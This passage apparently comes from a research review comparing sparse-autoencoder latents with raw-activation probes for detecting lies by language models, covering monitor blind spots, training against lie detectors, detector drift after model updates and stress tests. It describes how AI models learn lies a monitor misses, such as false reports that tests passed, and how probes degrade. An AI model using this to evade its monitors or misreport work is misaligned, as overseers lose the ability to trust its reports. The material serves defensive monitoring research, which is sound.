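Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers trained on latents with probes on raw activations across 60 datasets. The classifiers trained on max-pooled latents did better on 19.6% of the datasets when the raw-activation methods could read only the last token. That share fell to 8.7% when the researchers added attention probes to the raw-activation methods.

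In two of Tillman and Mossing's four tests of generalisation, max-pooled latents also did worse on unfamiliar data than their results on familiar data would suggest. This happened when the researchers trained on English and tested on other languages, as with "living room". Moving from single messages to longer conversations caused less difficulty.

### Useful latents that a search can miss

A latent classifier can also fail because researchers gave it the wrong latents. This happened in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025), which studied answerability, or whether a question can be answered from the available information. The researchers searched Gemma 2's latents using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages and questions. The best single latents were about 80% accurate on new SQuAD questions, compared with about 90% for a linear probe.

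Results were mixed on other datasets. Both methods did well on equations with missing variables, and a few latents matched the probe on another set of reading questions. Some latents did fairly well on questions about real and invented celebrities, where the probe did badly. At an earlier layer, the researchers found good latents for three of the other datasets, but the search on SQuAD had not selected them. Combining more of the SQuAD latents improved results only on SQuAD.

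This failure is likely for rare cases because researchers often choose latents by the difference between their average activations on positive and negative examples. Suppose 1% of the lies in the training data are false reports that software tests have passed, and one latent has an activation of 10 on those lies and 0 on everything else. Its average activation is 0.1 higher on lies than on honest answers. A latent for confident language that averages 0.5 higher on lies would rank above it, although it may be poor at predicting whether a given answer is a lie.

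Classifiers can perform worse when their latents are chosen without labels. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, built TopicScope, which uses latents to label the topic of each token as a model writes. They chose 150 latents from each of ten layers and fed them to small neural networks. For Gemma 3 4B, one network had an F1 score of 87.4% using the latents with the largest total activation, and 96.4% using those whose activation differed most between topics.

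These scores came from text that another model had written. When Gemma wrote its own answers, the first version assigned only 69% of tokens to a topic the user had asked about, compared with 95% for the second. The useful latents existed in both cases, and the monitor's weakness was much clearer on Gemma's own text.

### Latents and raw activations on lies

In July 2026, Moustafa and colleagues made the most direct comparison for lie detection, using layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B and a Gemma Scope SAE with 131,072 latents. They trained classifiers on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, and tested them on four datasets of other lies. They also trained classifiers on half of each test dataset and tested them on the other half, which shows how much signal is available when the training data fit the task.

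| Lie | Raw activations, trained on other lies | Latents, trained on other lies | Raw activations, trained on the same dataset | Latents, trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about the model | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Giving an answer the model believes is wrong in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
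| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

These are AUROC scores. The scores for classifiers trained on other lies are of little use for judging the SAE, because most are near chance for both methods. The last two columns are more informative, and in them the scores for latents and raw activations never differ by more than 0.03. If the SAE had lost most of the signal for one of the more detectable kinds of lie, the score for latents should have fallen towards 0.5. The small differences are therefore good evidence against a large loss on those datasets, at least for a classifier that can use many latents.

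For wrong answers in a harmful context, even the probe on raw activations scored only 0.61, so the SAE had little signal to lose. The classifiers trained on the same dataset used the model's activation after a follow-up question asking whether its last response was deceptive, with the answer "No" filled in. A monitor that uses only activations from the original answer might detect less deception.

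The main reported exception is the two datasets involving harmful contexts, where latents improved some individual scores. AUROC improved by at most 0.01. Recall changed more, but in both directions. On denials of hazardous knowledge, it rose from 0.20 to 0.36 for a classifier that combines pairs of features and fell from 0.32 to 0.13 for logistic regression. The recall figures use a fixed threshold, without matching false positive rates, so they may reflect a general shift in scores.

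An average score can also hide a kind of lie that the latents miss. When a dataset mixes several kinds of lie, its AUROC is the average of the scores for each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. If latents score 0.92 on 95% of the lies and do no better than chance on the other 5%, the overall score is 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.90. This drop of 0.02 is within the range in the table, and the researchers did not test whether such differences were statistically significant.

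Other evidence is less favourable to latents. Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes beat SAE classifiers at detecting deceptive behaviour. For sycophancy (undue deference to a user), *A Few Bad Neurons* (O'Brien, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% accuracy for raw activations and 93–100% for latents. Elsewhere, the same paper gives about 60% for raw activations and 80% for latents, so it doesn't show which works better.

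### How much raw activations contain

Probes on raw activations have improved since these comparisons. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, about half of which contained a statement the speaker knew was false. Their most flexible probe is a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and many tokens. After each action by an AI agent, they inserted a question, such as whether it had done anything the user had not asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

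On SHADE-Arena, a test in which agents carry out hidden side tasks, the best probes had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read the agents' actions as text but not their reasoning. The probes improved with more training data.

Another experiment used two versions of a model with different hidden goals. Both denied having a particular goal that only one of them had, so only that version was lying. Their visible text was the same, so no monitor could have told the lie from the truth by reading it. The flexible probe distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of 99.5%, and at one threshold it caught 94% of the lies with a false positive rate of 3%.

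The activations therefore contained information about lying that the text did not. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test SAE latents, so it is unknown how much of this information an SAE would keep. Repeating the experiment on an SAE's reconstructions would be a demanding test, because a classifier could not identify lies from the wording.

A monitor that tracks one latent needs few labelled examples, but probes on raw activations may not need many either. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained several kinds of classifier, including some on 1,024 latents, to detect dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B. With one to ten dishonest examples, using all 340 available honest ones instead of an equal number raised the average AUROC of the five best classifiers by 0.055. An operator who has seen only a few real lies could therefore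 improve a classifier by training it on many honest answers as well. However, the dishonest answers came from a benchmark that pressures models to lie, and a rarer kind of deception might be harder to learn from so few examples.

### Where latents have worked well

Goodfire, a company that develops and sells interpretability tools, reports the clearest practical success in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. Its classifiers check messages to AI agents run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses. To protect customers' privacy, the developers trained the classifiers on synthetic messages, although the classifiers would have to work on real ones. They use activations from Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the main model.

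Classifiers trained on SAE latents found more of the personal data in real messages than classifiers trained on raw activations did, including attention probes. Rakuten then deployed the latent-based classifiers to screen live user traffic. A small language model that the developers had fine-tuned for the task matched them at finding the exact boundaries of each item, and did better when partial matches counted.

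Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference from earlier studies. The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger, and the SAE was smaller relative to the model, which may have reduced feature splitting. The classifiers also labelled individual tokens instead of whole prompts, and much of the text was Japanese, which Llama handles less well. On English text alone, latents did not beat raw activations. Personal data also differ from deception because a phone number is visible in the text, so one can check whether the classifier found it.

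In TopicScope, Mallagundla and Patel conclude that SAEs are useful for keeping the monitor small but aren't needed for accuracy. For Gemma 3 4B, the best choice of latents matched raw activations with two of the three kinds of network and came within half a percentage point with the third. Networks that took a fixed set of latents as input had 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters, compared with 7.6 to 20.7 million for those that took raw activations. An operator can also look up what each latent responds to.

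Their SAEs come from Gemma Scope 2, whose training penalised frequent latents, so topics evidently remained easy to detect without dense latents. But topics are closely tied to the words in the text, and every token in the networks' training data belonged to one of seven known topics. When the researchers inserted jokes and small talk, the networks had to assign them one of those topics, and some versions did so with about as much confidence as for ordinary text. A monitor trained on known kinds of lies could similarly misclassify a new kind with no drop in confidence.

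### Which monitors are exposed to which flaws

| Monitor | Absorption and splitting | Discarded dense latents | Concept left in the reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One labelled latent | Highly exposed | Exposed if the concept's latent is dense | Exposed |
| Classifier on a few latents | Exposed where the selection omits a relevant latent | Exposed if someone filters out frequent latents | Exposed |
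| Classifier on all latents | Exposed mainly to cases missing from its training examples | Exposed only if SAE training prevented dense latents | Exposed, unless other latents reveal the concept |
| Linear probe on raw activations | Not exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed |

A monitor that tracks a single latent is the most fragile kind, and studies of larger classifiers provide little evidence that it works. Moustafa and colleagues' results on lies, for example, don't show that any single latent would have detected them. A classifier that uses about 20 latents covers more cases, but the standard selection method favours latents that respond to common cases, so the classifier can still miss a rare kind of lie even when one latent detects it well.

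When a classifier uses all latents and has suitable training examples, its main remaining weakness is the reconstruction error. The results on lies suggest that the resulting loss can be small, but the results on harmful intent suggest that it may show up only on unfamiliar data.

A linear probe avoids the SAE's flaws, but it is still limited by its training examples, as the role-play probes showed. If a probe and a latent classifier were trained on the same lies, both can miss the same kinds of deception. An operator who runs both monitors therefore can't treat their agreement as proof that an answer is honest.

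## Training with a detector in the loop, and detectors that go out of date

A monitor's blind spot does limited harm as long as training doesn't push the model towards it. If absorption has left a gap in a "deception" latent, the monitor misses only the lies that happen to fall into that gap. But when developers use the monitor's verdicts to train the model, lies that the monitor misses get more reward than lies it catches, so training can make the missed lies more common.

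Training also changes the model's activations, so an SAE or probe built for one version of a model may give wrong results on the next, even if the monitor's outputs weren't used in training.

### What a lie earns

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a training process with two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers prefer lies because they don't recognise them. Expensive labellers do recognise lies but can't check every answer, so a lie detector decides which answers they see. An undetected lie earns a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share t of the lies, the average lie earns

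2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Honesty earns more reward than lying when the average reward for a lie is below 1, which requires the detector to catch more than a third of lies. A detector that catches 80% of them lowers the average to −0.4.

But the model can learn which lies get through. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of a coding assistant's lies, and the 5% it misses are all false reports that software tests have passed. The average lie earns a reward of −0.85, but a false test report earns 2. Training would discourage other lies and encourage false test reports. As these made up a growing share of the assistant's lies, the monitor's recall would fall from 95% towards zero, even though nobody had changed the monitor.

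Many training methods have the model write several answers to the same prompt and then reinforce those with above-average rewards. Suppose a truthful answer gets a reward of 1, an undetected lie gets 2 and a detected lie gets −1. In a group of four truthful answers, three detected lies and one undetected lie, the average reward is 0.375. Each truthful answer is 0.625 above the average, and the undetected lie is 1.625 above it. Training therefore reinforces the undetected lie most strongly, even though the detector caught three of the four lies, far more than the one third above which lying has a lower average reward than telling the truth.

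A detector can have this effect without being part of the reward formula. Cundy and Gleave point out that giving labellers a "deception alarm" has the same effect if they look harder at the answers that set it off.

### When training produced honest models

Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. An answer counts as deceptive if it directly contradicts the information in the prompt. The researchers trained a detector on 5% of the examples, used it to label the rest, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on those labels.

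They compared two training algorithms. With GRPO, the model writes groups of answers itself, and a separate reward model, which has learned from the labels, scores them. With DPO, the model learns from the existing pairs and never tries out answers of its own, which makes DPO an "off-policy" method. Three of the trained models gave these results on 100 test prompts:

| Algorithm | Detector's recall during labelling | Answers that were lies |
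|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Across all runs, GRPO models lied in more than 85% of their answers once the detector's recall fell below roughly 70–75%. With DPO, lying increased gradually as recall fell, and stayed below 25% at realistic levels of recall. Before this training, Llama lied in about 22% of its answers, partly because some prompts told it that outsiders were forcing it to lie.

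Three conditions favoured honesty:

- **An accurate detector.** The researchers recommend a recall above 90% on the kind of answers the model will give.
- **Little exploration.** DPO models could not test which of their own lies earned a high reward.
- **A strong tie to an honest starting model.** GRPO includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. At a recall of about 70%, a weak penalty led to lies in about 90% of answers, and a strong one brought lying close to zero. At a recall of about 90%, the penalty mattered much less.

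The reward model helps explain why a recall of one third was far too low. It had to learn from the labels which lies would go undetected, and an accurate detector left few examples of such lies. In one version of the experiment, the reward model recognised about 70% of the undetected lies when the detector's recall was around 60%, but only about 35% when recall was 88%. Training with a reward model that learned from more informative labels still produced deceptive models up to a recall of about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model.

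A good detector therefore protects partly because the training process has little information about the detector's mistakes. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to learn these mistakes from fewer examples. They also note that developers now train reasoning models with increasingly weak penalties for drift. But detection got easier as model size increased, with the detector's AUROC rising from 0.981 on a model with 1 billion parameters to 0.995 on one with 70 billion.

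The lies in this dataset are also easier to catch than some others. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* caught only 9% of one model's spontaneous lies at its normal threshold. With the rewards above, a lie would then receive 1.73 on average, so a model would get more reward from lying than from honesty even if it could not tell which lies the detector missed.

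False alarms can also weaken the incentive to be honest. In a version of the process where nobody checks flagged answers, each one gets a reward of −1. If the detector wrongly flags a share p of truthful answers, the average reward for honesty falls to 1 − 2p, and the break-even recall rises from one third to (1 + 2p)/3. The increase is modest, since a false positive rate of 10% raises the break-even recall to just 40%. But in preliminary runs, lying became more common again when recall rose above 90%, where false alarms were frequent. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the false alarms give the reward model extra information about how the detector behaves.

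### How far the result applies to SAE-based monitors

The main detector was a linear probe on raw activations, so it had none of an SAE's gaps. It read the activations of the original Llama model as that model processed the trained model's answers. Training could therefore lower the detector's scores only by changing the answers, not by changing how the trained model represents deception. A monitor normally reads the activations of the model writing the answer, and the experiment does not show how training would affect a detector used that way.

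Almost all of the most deceptive model's answers scored below the threshold used in training, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies, but it would also have caused more false alarms.

Cundy and Gleave also built an SAE-based detector, though they did not report training a model with it. They selected 1,598 latents whose labels contained words such as "lie" and "deceit", and trained a linear classifier on each latent's highest, lowest and average activation. Its AUROC was 0.903, compared with 0.993 for the probe on raw activations. The probe was also much better when both had only 300 labelled examples, although preselecting latents might be expected to help with so little data.

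We can roughly estimate what this difference could mean for training by assuming that the scores of lies and of truthful answers follow bell curves of equal width. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe's AUROC of 0.993 corresponds to a recall of about 87%, close to the 91% that the researchers measured. The SAE-based detector's AUROC of 0.903 corresponds to a recall of about 31% at the same false positive rate, which is below the one-third break-even point. To reach a recall of 90%, the SAE-based detector would have to flag about 29% of truthful answers.

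The weaker result may come from the choice of latents rather than the SAE itself. The same method, searching labels for words about lying, found mostly silent latents in the Secret Agenda game. A classifier that could use every latent might have come closer to the probe, as Moustafa and colleagues' classifiers did on several kinds of lie.

### Training on a probe's reading of toxicity

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested whether a probe stays useful after developers train a model on the probe's scores. They had a version of Gemma 3 1B without safety training respond to toxic online comments, and used linear probes to estimate from the model's activations whether its response was toxic.

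In preference training with DPO, the model wrote five responses to each comment. It then learned to prefer the one with the lowest toxicity score over the one with the highest. In fine-tuning, the model learned to predict toxic comments while minimising

L + λp

where L is the ordinary loss for predicting text, p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the activations are toxic, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Before training, 22–23% of the model's responses were toxic.

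| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC of the training probes | AUROC of new probes trained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, scores from a text classifier | 11% | – | 0.770 |
| DPO, scores from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.926 |
| DPO, scores from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning without a penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning with one probe's penalty | 35% | 0.942 | 0.973 |

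Preference training on probe scores reduced toxicity and left it easy to detect. Fine-tuning with a penalty barely reduced toxicity and made the old probe somewhat less accurate. A new probe could still detect toxicity, so it remained in the activations, along a slightly different direction. The researchers believe that fine-tuning mostly lowered the old probe's scores without changing their order much, in which case a lower threshold would restore much of its accuracy.

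They attribute the difference to preference training rewarding a model for continuing to distinguish toxic from harmless responses. The difference may also have a simpler explanation. In preference training, the probe scored only responses that the model had written before training, so the model was not rewarded for changing its activations. In fine-tuning, the penalty fell whenever the probe scored the activations as less toxic, even if the model had not become less toxic. This doesn't explain why training on the text classifier's scores damaged detection the most.

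The evidence is weak. Each result comes from a single training run, and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 15% is four responses. Toxicity is also visible in the text, which makes it a poor stand-in for deception that leaves no visible sign.

Wehner and Fritz did not test SAE latents. A penalty on a "deception" latent would have the added weakness of being zero wherever absorption keeps the latent inactive.

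### Probes and thresholds after a model update

Detectors can also fail after model updates unrelated to monitoring. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B to detect harmful requests, personal data, high-stakes situations and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then froze the probes and tested them after twelve kinds of update to the models.

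Fine-tuning degraded probes far more often than quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Quantization lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43–54% of cases, and in about 14% it left the AUROC below 0.70. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on only 256 examples of refusals lowered ordinary probes' scores by 8.1 points, while quantization alone had no comparable effect.

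Fine-tuning had mostly moved the signal rather than erasing it. New probes that Duan trained on the updated activations typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. Another repair needed no labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the frozen probe to the mapped activations. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, where success meant recovering at least half of the lost AUROC or getting it back above 0.70.

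A stable AUROC does not guarantee a stable monitor, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then tested the probes after 16 public model updates. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons, and Duan's criteria would not have flagged any of them.

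Suppose a detector's scores for harmless answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for lies average 4 with the same spread. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless answers and 95% of the lies. If an update raises every score by 1.3, the false positive rate rises to about 15%, and the operator will soon notice. If it lowers every score by 1.3, false alarms almost disappear, but the share of lies flagged drops to 64%. The AUROC is the same in all three cases because the order of the scores has not changed.

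The downward shift is more dangerous because the monitor appears to be working unusually well. Shire and Kim saw the false positive rate fall by at least half in one of the 18 comparisons and at least double in ten. A downward shift would be especially harmful if the detector's verdicts also set the reward. A drop in recall from 95% to 64% would move a detector from the range where Cundy and Gleave's GRPO models became honest to the range where they lied. Since every training step changes the model slightly, a detector that reads the model's activations could drift this way during the training it is meant to guide.

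Operators can correct the threshold without new examples of lies. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and used the scores to set a new threshold. This brought the false positive rate back to its target in all nine comparisons in their first phase. Mapping the activations back to the old model, as Duan did, preserved the order of the scores but often left the false positive rate far from its target.

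### Frozen SAEs on fine-tuned models

SAEs can also go out of date when developers fine-tune the model, and they are expensive to retrain. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) took SAEs trained on base models and tested them on the chat versions. The SAEs worked almost as well on the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, except on the fewer than 1% of activations that were unusually large. They did not work on the chat version of the first Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed much more than usual. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* also found that how well SAEs transfer depends on the model and on how developers fine-tuned it.

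Good reconstruction can hide large changes in which latents fire. When Galichin and colleagues applied base-model SAEs to chat models from three families, reconstruction was only about 9% worse than with SAEs trained on the chat models. But on the 13–17% of tokens where the two models' activations differed most, the sets of active latents overlapped by only 10–50%.

They also looked for latents in Gemma 2 2B that fired more on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. Only five latents were among the 64 strongest in both the base model and the chat model. An analyst who had chosen the base model's top 64 would have kept watching 59 that were not among the chat model's strongest. Steering with the chat model's latents strongly affected its refusals, while steering with the base model's latents had much less effect, so the change was not just noise in the ranking. Some of the difference may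 come from the set-up, because the researchers read the base model's activations at a line break and the chat model's at the end of its chat template.

### Frozen SAEs on compressed models

Compression makes a model cheaper to run, and operators usually judge it by how well the model still predicts text. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) shows that this measure can miss damage to the features an SAE-based monitor uses. Storing the weights of Gemma 2 2B with 7 bits slightly improved its predictions but degraded 18.7% of the active latents. At 6 bits, only 51.3% of the active latents survived, though most of the others were blurred rather than completely destroyed. Duan's probes still worked well after quantization, but the probes and the latents were tested differently, and the lowest precision Duan used was not applied in the same way.

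Pruning, another form of compression, sets some of a model's weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while a method called Wanda also considers how active each weight's input is. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, removed half of the weights in Gemma 2 2B and tested frozen Gemma Scope SAEs. The middle layers, where analysts often place an SAE, suffered most:

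| Model, layers 9–17 | Preservation of predictions | Removal of a misleading correlation | Selective removal of one concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not pruned | 0.989 | 0.305 | 0.042 |
| Wanda | 0.989 | 0.240 | 0.030 |
| Magnitude pruning | 0.964 | 0.130 | 0.009 |

Higher scores are better in every column. The last two columns measure whether removing a few chosen latents has the intended effect on a classifier. After magnitude pruning, the score for selective removal fell by nearly 80%, although replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions still preserved the model's predictions fairly well.

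The researchers derive a limit on how much the reconstruction can suffer. If pruning changes an activation x by δ, the new error satisfies

‖x′ − x̂′‖ ≤ ‖x − x̂‖ + (1 + K)‖δ‖

where x′ = x + δ and K is the most by which the SAE can magnify a change in its input. With an old error of 2, a change of 0.5 and K = 1, the new error is at most 3. This doesn't protect any particular latent. A latent that sits just above its threshold can fall silent after a tiny change. The proof also requires that small changes in the input never cause sudden jumps in the reconstruction. JumpReLU latents do jump at their thresholds, so the proof does not strictly cover the Gemma Scope SAEs in the experiment.

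The number of active latents (L0) helps distinguish failures that have the same reconstruction score. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, also tested official SAEs on pruned versions of Gemma 2 2B. Removing 30% of the weights by magnitude raised the unexplained variance from 27% to 37% and cut L0 from 89 to 53. Removing 50% with Wanda raised the unexplained variance to the same level but increased L0 to 112. A monitor would probably miss more in the first model and raise more false alarms in the second. The 30% magnitude pruning also made the model several times worse at predicting text, so few operators would deploy it.

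Borobia and colleagues report that rare latents survive pruning better than frequent ones, which would help a monitor that relies on a rare "deception" latent. They trained one SAE on the original model and another on the pruned model, and counted a latent as surviving if the two SAEs had closely matching decoder directions. In one case, 76% of the rarest fifth of latents survived, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. But the two SAEs seem to have started from the same random values, and fewer than 4% of latents matched when the starting values differed. Rare latents get few updates during training, so some may have matched only because neither copy had moved far from its starting point.

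Operators don't always need to train a new SAE. Kissane and colleagues continued training their Mistral SAE on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations, and the result was about as good as a new SAE trained on 800 million. They did not check whether the latents were still as easy to interpret.

A new SAE can also introduce new gaps. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, compared the original SAE with one trained on a Wanda-pruned Gemma 2 2B. The new SAE explained more of the variance in the residual stream (88% vs. 87%), and full absorption almost disappeared. But the score that includes partial absorption rose from 0.11 to 0.36, and the average letter was split across 2.4 latents instead of 1.2. An operator who replaces an SAE after an update therefore has to test the monitor again.

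## Stress tests that would expose a blind spot

A team can test an SAE-based monitor for blind spots before a lie gets through. In the coding assistant example, the company would first set the monitor's threshold so that it flags, say, 1% of harmless answers, and then keep that threshold fixed for every test. The threshold is unreliable if it is set on too few answers. With 1,000 harmless answers, a measured false positive rate of 1% is compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 1.8%. With 10,000, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

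### Recall for each kind of lie

The basic test measures the monitor's recall, the share of lies it flags, separately for each kind of lie. The team collects labelled lies and sorts them into kinds, such as false test reports, denials of having deleted a file, and invented citations. If recall is much lower for one kind than for the others, the team has probably found a blind spot.

An overall figure can hide this, as in the earlier example of false test reports. Moustafa and colleagues trained a probe on Mistral Small 3.1. At one fixed threshold, it flagged 99% of the lies the model told when instructed to convince a user of something false about itself, but almost none of the model's false denials that it had hazardous knowledge.

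The team could start with the 16 kinds of deception that Natarajan and colleagues used. It should also vary the topic and language within each kind, because a latent can fail on one topic or in one language but work elsewhere. The test can't show anything about kinds of lies not on the list.

### How many cases each kind needs

Suppose the monitor misses a share m of one kind of lie. The chance that it catches all of n independent cases is

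(1 − m)ⁿ

With m = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. So if the monitor catches all 300, the team can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1% of such lies. In general, this bound is about 3/n.

The bound holds only for the kinds of lies in the sample. If the 300 lies are all false test reports, they provide no evidence about invented citations. If they are spread evenly over ten kinds, each kind has 30 cases, and the monitor could still miss up to 9.5% of the lies of any one kind. For a kind with only three cases, the miss rate could be as high as 63%.

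The table shows how many cases the team needs if the monitor misses none of them:

| Miss rate to rule out | Cases for one kind | Cases for ten kinds, 95% confidence in each bound | Cases for ten kinds, 95% confidence in all ten bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 290 | 510 |
| 5% | 59 | 590 | 1,040 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,990 | 5,280 |

The last column is higher because, when ten separate bounds each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be 40%.

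To keep the bound at 1%, the team must increase the number of cases of a kind to 473 if the monitor misses one, and to 628 if it misses two. The cases must also be independent, because three hundred rewordings of 30 situations provide little more evidence than 30 cases.

### Using a probe to find misses

Labelled lies are scarce, so the team can also search ordinary traffic with a linear probe on raw activations. The team sets the probe to the same false positive rate as the monitor, runs both on recent answers, and has people read the answers that only the probe flags. If each detector flags 1,000 of 100,000 answers and both flag the same 200, reviewers read the other 800 that the probe flagged, or a random sample of them.

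If the answers that only the activation-based detector flags include real lies, and especially if those lies resemble one another, the monitor is missing lies that the activations could have revealed. The team should also read some of the answers that only the monitor flags, because the two detectors may be catching different lies. This comparison can't find lies that both detectors miss.

### Separate probes on the activation, reconstruction and error

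Once the team has enough missed lies of one kind, it can split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the error to find out which contains the signal. It trains separate probes on the whole activation, the reconstruction and the error, using the same examples for each. It then compares the probes' recall on new examples at the same false positive rate.

| Activation probe | Reconstruction probe | Error probe | Likely explanation |
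|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the lies | Detects them | Either result | Latents that the monitor doesn't use carry the signal |
| Detects the lies | Misses them | Detects them | The signal is mostly in the error |
| Misses the lies | Misses them | Misses them | This layer has no linear signal, or the probes had too few examples |

A probe that succeeds on the SAE's error doesn't by itself show a blind spot, because the reconstruction may contain the same signal. In *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, a 2026 study of SAEs in image inspection, a detector of abnormal images had an AUROC of 0.872 on the original activations, 0.837 on the reconstruction and 0.870 on the error. The error was almost as informative as the whole activation, but the reconstruction also kept most of the signal. The warning sign for a monitor is a probe that does much better on the activations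 than on the reconstruction.

The team should repeat the comparison on unfamiliar data, using both the old probes and newly trained ones, because the reconstruction probe in Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent fell behind mainly on the shifted test set. None of these probes shows whether the model uses the information to lie.

### Adding latents one at a time

If the reconstruction contains the signal, the team can look for the latents that carry it. The team starts with the monitor's current latents and adds whichever other latent most improves recall on the missed lies. After each addition, it retrains the classifier, resets the threshold to a 1% false positive rate, and measures recall on lies it did not use to choose the latent.

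Suppose recall on false test reports rises from 5% to 85% when the team adds the "test results" latent. This suggests that that latent has absorbed the deception signal for those reports, and the team can use the absorption metric to check whether the latent's direction accounts for the missing score. If recall rises by only a few points as the team adds each of 20 latents, the signal is probably split among them.

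The team needs to choose latents using one set of lies and test them on another, because an SAE has so many latents that some can match a few lies by chance. If 16,000 latents each fired at random on 5% of answers, about two would fire on any given set of three missed lies. The test also finds latents only for the kinds of lie in the sample.

### Restoring dense latents

If analysts excluded latents that fire too often, they can put these dense latents back and retrain the classifier. As a control, they can retrain it with the same number of randomly chosen ordinary latents instead. If only the dense latents improve recall at the same false positive rate, excluding them removed useful information.

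The deceptive and honest conversations should be equally long, as in the test proposed earlier for a deceptive role, and should cover the same topics. The team should restore opposed pairs of latents together. Gemma Scope 2 has no dense latents, so the team can't run this test on it and has to compare the reconstruction with the raw activation instead.

### Alarms on unusual reconstruction errors

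The team can set an alarm on the size of the reconstruction error without any examples of lies. They measure the error on ordinary harmless answers and set the alarm to go off above, say, the 99th percentile. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a broader score that combines the error with the number of active latents, on the reasoning that an unusual input either leaves a large error or needs many latents, often ones that rarely fire.

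The team tests the alarm on lies the monitor misses and on harmless but unusual text, such as rare programming languages. If the alarm goes off on many of the missed lies, the dictionary probably covers that kind of answer badly. If it goes off equally often on the harmless text, it is detecting unfamiliar text rather than deception.

The absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety. If the squared error is usually around 200, a missing concept with a strength of 3 adds only 9. Absorption can happen without increasing the error at all, so the alarm could miss every false test report in the earlier example.

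### Leaving out one kind of deception at a time

The team will eventually meet a kind of lie that it has no examples of. It can simulate this by training the classifier on nine of its ten kinds of lie, testing it on the tenth, and repeating until each kind has been left out once. A large drop in accuracy on the left-out kind, compared with a classifier trained on all ten, shows that the monitor depends on training examples of that kind.

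Such drops can be severe. The probe that scored an AUROC of 0.13 on false denials of hazardous knowledge had been trained on other lies. When Moustafa and colleagues trained a probe on half of the hazardous-knowledge dataset, using activations from a follow-up question about deception, it scored 0.95 on the other half.

The differences can be just as large between datasets that all involve deception. Natarajan and colleagues found that their generic probe had an AUROC of 0.984 when the model was told to convince someone of a falsehood, but only 0.374 on lies about known facts under pressure. Training a probe with instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC on those lies to 0.697. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice among three layers explained 2.7%. A team with limited time should therefore vary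 its examples of deception before it tries more layers.

This test can still be too easy, because the kind left out may resemble one of the other nine. In that case, good recall doesn't show that the monitor would recognise something truly new. Small changes in wording can also alter SAE readings considerably, according to *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025).

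### Repeating the tests after every update

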